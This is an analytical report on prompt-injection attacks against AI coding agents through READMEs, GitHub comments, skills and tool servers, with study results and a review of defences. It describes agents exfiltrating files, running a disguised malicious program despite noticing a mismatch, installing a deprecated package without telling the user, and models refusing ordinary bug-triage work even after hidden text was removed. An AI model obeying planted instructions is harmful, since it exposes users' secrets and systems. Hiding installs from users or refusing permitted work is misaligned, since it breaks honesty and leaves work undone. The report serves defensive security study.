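A README is a software project's introductory page rather than a rule file, but agents read it for installation instructions. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 READMEs from GitHub and added an instruction to send a private file somewhere else. They tested an agent that operates a whole computer, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data left the machine, a stricter standard than AIShellJack's. The highest success rate was 85%.

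Instructions phrased as commands worked better than suggestions, which the agent tended to skip as optional. Moving the instruction to a linked page made it slightly more effective, though it worked less often when the agent had to follow more than two links. The agent usually refused or failed to email the file, even when it would copy the same file to a stranger's server. Kao and colleagues think the model had learned to treat email, but not file transfers, as risky. Each combination of task and link depth had only seven trials, so these comparisons are rough.

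Human readers did no better. Fifteen people from a European university, most of them with a background in computing or engineering, each read three of the altered READMEs, and none identified the planted instruction. Kao and colleagues had asked them to comment on clarity and deliberately did not mention security. The result is good evidence that ordinary reading offers little protection, but a maintainer might still notice the same sentence in a pull request, where GitHub marks it as new and the maintainer has reason to ask why somebody added it.

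### Newer models and real attackers

Models have improved since these tests, but careful wording can still deceive them. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published a demonstration of an attack on Claude Code and Codex in its *Exploit Brief*. The institute's researchers modified a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They added a harmful program disguised as part of a security check, and a short README note recommending the check. When they asked an agent to test the library's security, it ran the program.

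The researchers wrote the text for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same text also worked on GPT-5.5 and two newer Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The Hacker News reports that the newer models sometimes detected a mismatch between the program and its supposed source code but ran the program anyway. The demonstration doesn't measure how often the attack works, and nobody has reported a real attacker using it. Both agents were in modes where an automatic check, rather than the user, approves most commands. The Hacker News described these modes as opt-in, but Claude Code's interactive sessions now start in one, so the need for such a mode limits the attack less than it did.

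Agents obey blunter instructions less often. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction telling coding agents to delete the tool's tests and code. AI Now reports that Claude Code detected and stopped it, but other agents did not.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found 43 attacks hidden in GitHub issues and pull requests. They replayed each one on five models, with a short description of the targeted agent's job, such as labelling bug reports. They recorded the commands the models requested but did not run them. They also tested each item without its hidden text, and counted an action as obedience only if the hidden text had caused it.

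Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never obeyed. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model, obeyed eight of the 43. Text that dictated its verdict on an issue worked most often, in four of eight cases, compared with four of 19 attempts to steal secrets. Luna's result is more worrying than the overall rate suggests, because projects are likely to choose a cheap, fast model for an agent that reads every new issue.

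Opus returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet to 16. Not answering protects an agent from the hidden instruction but also leaves the bug report unlabeled. Some of these refusals persisted after Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text.

Each model gave only one response, so the test may have missed attacks that need several steps. Much of the difference from AI Now's result is probably due to how the attacks were worded. Many of the real attackers wrote conspicuous fake system messages, whereas AI Now's researchers wrote something that looked like normal documentation. Real attackers can also write text that looks normal, as Forever Security found when it tested the AGENTS.md file from its customer's machine.

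### From a success rate to a risk

Laboratory tests measure how often an agent obeys an attack it has read, but not how often it encounters one. Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub gives a rough estimate of one attack per 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. A triage agent (one that sorts bug reports) that read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 0.3% chance of encountering an attack. At Luna's rate of obedience, it would have about a 0.06% chance of following one. But attackers don't choose targets at random. Four of the 43 attacks were in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI and three were in Microsoft's agent-framework, so the risk is much higher than average for a few famous projects and lower for most others.

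The published rates can also understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Most of these tests gave each text one chance, but an attacker who fails can rewrite the text and try again.

### Hidden text on GitHub

The 43 attacks come from a census of 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026. Nakibly, of the security company Radware and the Technion in Israel, and Babo, also of Radware, searched for HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent usually receives. They found 2,281 HTML comments addressed to AI agents.

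Only 2% were attacks. Two thirds were messages from projects to their own agents, for example to reserve a task so that no other agent starts it. Most of the rest either changed how an agent writes, for example by asking Copilot to review in Japanese, or restricted what it may do.

Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal secrets from the agent's environment, 16 to use the agent for some other task, and 8 to dictate the agent's verdict. Eleven of the 16 came from one account and were meant to get agents to star and follow its repositories. Nine of the 43 named the targeted agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's automation files first.

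Manual review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that a language model had labelled as attacks. The reviewers found the other eleven confirmed attacks among items that the model had put in a different category. A search for suspicious phrases returned 123 matches, of which 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. An unchecked count from an automatic scanner could therefore be more than twenty times too high.

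Some of Nakibly and Babo's judgements are debatable. They count a probe as an attack if it sends data to a collection service such as webhook.site, even though security researchers often use these services. Excluding such probes would remove at most six cases.

Attacks in READMEs were rarer still. Four READMEs among the two million most-starred repositories contained one. The four contained two distinct texts, each found in a repository and its renamed copy. One was an instruction for language models to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other was an instruction for agents to download and run a long training job without asking the user, which may have been a maintainer's careless attempt at convenience. A check of 250,000 READMEs in new repositories found no attacks.

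Invisible Unicode characters, which Pillar Security used in its demonstration, appeared in just 1,777 of the two million READMEs, almost always for legitimate reasons such as emojis or Persian spelling. Only one of those READMEs contained a hidden instruction for agents, which was to praise a contributor's work.

The census doesn't cover rule files, where TrapDoor's attacker hid text, or visible instructions, such as the issue title aimed at Cline's agent. The closest thing to a census of rule files is Mitiga Labs' scan of more than 50,000 instruction files from over 7,000 public repositories. It can't show how common poisoned rule files are, because the collection includes malicious samples that Mitiga generated or took from research papers, and Mitiga gives no total for malicious files. People checked the findings that Mitiga describes as "in the wild", and Mitiga advises treating any other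 flag as a reason to review a file, not as proof of malware.

### Malicious skills

Researchers have confirmed many more malicious skills than malicious READMEs. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills, based on their behaviour, in a snapshot of 98,380, or about one in 630. A single actor who imitated well-known brands accounted for 54.1% of the activity. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

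Other counts differ widely. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) lists 76 malicious skills on the marketplace ClawHub that human reviewers confirmed, including copies republished under new names. The researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. These numbers don't form a trend, because the researchers searched different collections at different times and treated copies differently. One attacker can also raise a count by uploading dozens of near-identical skills in an afternoon.

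*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) measures false alarms among flagged skills. Of the flagged skills on which reviewers reached a decision, 83% were malicious. Counting security-testing tools as malicious raises the figure to 89%, though whether they are malicious depends on who uses them. Some skills had "stealer" in their names, but 82 hid the attack inside something that looked legitimate.

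Most malicious skills use an agent to deliver ordinary malware. In *MalSkillBench*'s collection, 86.3% offered a harmless-looking task but included instructions to first install a fake prerequisite program, aimed at either the user or the agent. Adnan Khan had used the same kind of request in the issue title he tested on Cline's agent.

### Vulnerable, changing and abandoned tool servers

The large surveys of tool servers mainly count weaknesses, which are a poor guide to how many servers are malicious. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and scanned the source code of 14,353. The scanner found a serious weakness in 11.14%. Kraishan then checked the scanner's accuracy against 414 hand-labelled findings and lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. The most common problem was a server that anyone on the network could use without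 logging in, which is usually the owner's mistake. *Exposed by Design* (2026) also reports vulnerabilities in 414 servers that were running on the internet in July 2026.

Kraishan found that about half the servers with several versions had changed what they advertised to agents, and 40.6% had done so silently. Another 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name, and existing users get no notice of this through the protocol. Most of these changes are presumably routine, but the rug pull Invariant Labs described, in which a server changes its tool description after approval, would look the same. A client that warned about every change, as Invariant recommended, would therefore often interrupt users over harmless ones.

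Coding agents also install servers that nobody maintains. In November 2026 Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* described research by Glow Labs into recorded coding sessions. In 98% of the cases, developers had asked for a tool server without naming a package, and the agent supplied the name of an abandoned one, apparently from its training data. Glow Labs examined only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

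Glow Labs found four serious flaws in Anthropic's old reference servers, which were archived in May 2025. One flaw, in a server for controlling a web browser, could let planted text start any program on the machine, even if the user had approved only browsing. The maintainers replied that they would not fix the flaws in the archived project. In one session, an agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

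npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of these packages since July 2025. Nobody has reported an attack through the flaws, and the servers' authors meant no harm. The danger is that an attacker could exploit an honest server that a developer never knowingly chose.

### Does a planted file add any risk?

OpenAI told NVIDIA's red team that a planted AGENTS.md file adds no significant risk when the library that writes it is already malicious. According to NVIDIA's published timeline, OpenAI asked on 24 July 2025 what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a developer would see the result in the diff (the list of changed lines). NVIDIA answered four days later that an AI-assisted attack can adapt to its target, and that manual review of diffs has limits.

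Later attacks mostly support OpenAI's position in cases where the malicious code and the agent run on the same machine. In the Nx attack, ordinary code stole far more working secrets than the agents found. SANDWORM_MODE's tool server and TrapDoor's rule files contained instructions for agents to collect secrets that the malware could mostly take without them.

The best argument on NVIDIA's side is that an agent may have permissions that malicious code lacks. Codex worked in an isolated environment with internet access turned off, so a malicious library there would have had trouble sending anything out. But the agent could open a pull request, and if the developer merged it, the harmful change would run wherever the program ran. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review of such attacks, describes an attack through GitHub's tool server, whose token can let an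 agent read any repository the token covers without asking about each file.

The library could have inserted NVIDIA's five-minute delay directly, but it would have needed code to find the right place in each victim's program. A model can find the place and insert the delay from one general instruction, then conceal the change with a harmless-sounding summary. The concealment matters most for developers who read summaries more carefully than diffs.

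Persistence is a weaker argument for rule files. Once committed, they can stay in a repository after the library that wrote them is removed, but so can hooks, which run whether or not the model follows instructions.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable for the attack NVIDIA reported, but it assumes that malicious code is already running. No malicious code runs in the cases of TrapDoor's pull requests, the hidden GitHub comments and AI Now's README until an agent follows the text. The agent then gives the attacker access they didn't have before, so the comparison with a compromised dependency doesn't apply.

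### Trust prompts

Vendors rely on trust prompts because projects need to run their own build commands, and an editor can't reliably tell an unusual command from a malicious one. The developer at least knows where the project came from. Anthropic used this reasoning when it declined Adversa AI's report, holding that someone who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration.

AWS took a different position on workspace trust in June 2026. Its Amazon Q plugins could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files when a developer opened the project (CVE-2026-12957). AWS acknowledged that the developer first had to trust the workspace, but still treated the behaviour as a flaw and fixed it. On this view, trusting a folder doesn't mean approving every command inside it. AWS didn't explain in its bulletin whether the plugins now require separate approval before running such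 commands.

Critics such as SafeDep object that users accept the prompt without reading it. This is plausible, because a developer who opens a project has already decided to work on it, and "yes" was the default in all four agents that Adversa AI compared. However, the critics are judging from experience, not from measured acceptance rates. If they are right, the prompt mostly establishes who is responsible after an attack. A prompt that lists the programs about to start, as Gemini CLI's does, at least gives the user a reason to decline.

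The Hacker News points out that requiring users to approve each step would stop attacks like AI Now's, but it would remove the automation people wanted, and tired users miss things. Automatic approval avoids the fatigue but failed in AI Now's demonstration. That attack used a README rather than a configuration file, so it did not rely on a class of weakness for which Anthropic had issued three patches in six months, by AI Now's count.

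Several vendors have also fixed a flaw in how agents check file locations. A project can contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another file elsewhere on the machine. An agent that doesn't check where the link leads may access files outside the folder the user trusted. AWS fixed this in Amazon Q (CVE-2026-12958), and AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports fixes in Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity. Augment and Windsurf were still vulnerable when Wiz published the flaw.

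### What the other defences stop

The remaining defences each work on a different part of an attack.

| Defence | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's hidden-text warning | Invisible Unicode in a file that someone views on the website | HTML comments and plain text |
| Removing HTML comments before the agent reads | Instructions in those comments | Instructions in visible text |
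| Sandbox | Access to files and networks outside it | Harmful changes to the project itself |
| Signed publishing | Releases that a thief publishes with a stolen token, if installers reject unsigned ones | New malicious packages, and bad code in a genuine build |
| Registry scanning | Code that looks malicious | Convincing text, and downloads before removal |

Removing HTML comments would have blocked all 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census. In their replay, no model obeyed once the comments were gone. But removing them would also delete the messages that projects send to their own agents, which became about five times as common between June and September 2026. Nakibly and Babo therefore suggest removing only outsiders' comments. They also advise developers to check who wrote a message before an agent acts on it, because anyone who can comment can imitate a project's messages. They found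 47 messages in ten projects that recorded an approval or a skipped check, which an attacker would have good reason to forge.

A sandbox can prevent harm even when the model obeys. In a test by Kao and colleagues, OpenDevin, another agent, found the private file and issued the correct command to send it out, but the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. They call this a gap in capability, not security, because the model had still been fooled, though the sandbox did keep the file private. Sandboxes can also have flaws. AI Now cites two in Claude Code's sandbox during 2026, although its own demonstration didn't involve an escape. NVIDIA's test shows a different limit, which is that harmful code could leave the isolated environment in an ordinary pull request.

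Signed publishing is a defense against stolen tokens. After they were attacked, Nx and Cline both stopped using permanent npm tokens. This makes a repeat harder, but it would not have stopped TrapDoor's attacker, who published new packages, or the Amazon Q attacker, whose code went through Amazon's own release process.

Registry scanners are often fast, but developers can keep downloading a package after a scanner flags it, as they did with the unauthorised Cline release. Scanners are also much better at detecting malicious code than text written to persuade an agent. Kao and colleagues tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models on their altered READMEs, and none detected the instructions reliably without also flagging too many harmless files.

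Registries have fewer options when a package is vulnerable but not malicious. npm removes malware, but Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow told Help Net Security that he had found no case of npm removing a package for its vulnerabilities. npm lets owners withdraw a package only if it has a single owner, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and no other public packages that depend on it. The abandoned GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. Marking it as deprecated would produce a warning, but the agent in Glow Labs' recorded session had already ignored one.

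Limiting what an agent can do depends less on anyone noticing the attack. Nakibly and Babo point out that an agent for sorting bug reports needs to read issues and add labels, but doesn't need a token that can change code. If it has no such token and no other secrets, a hidden instruction can at worst make it mislabel a bug.
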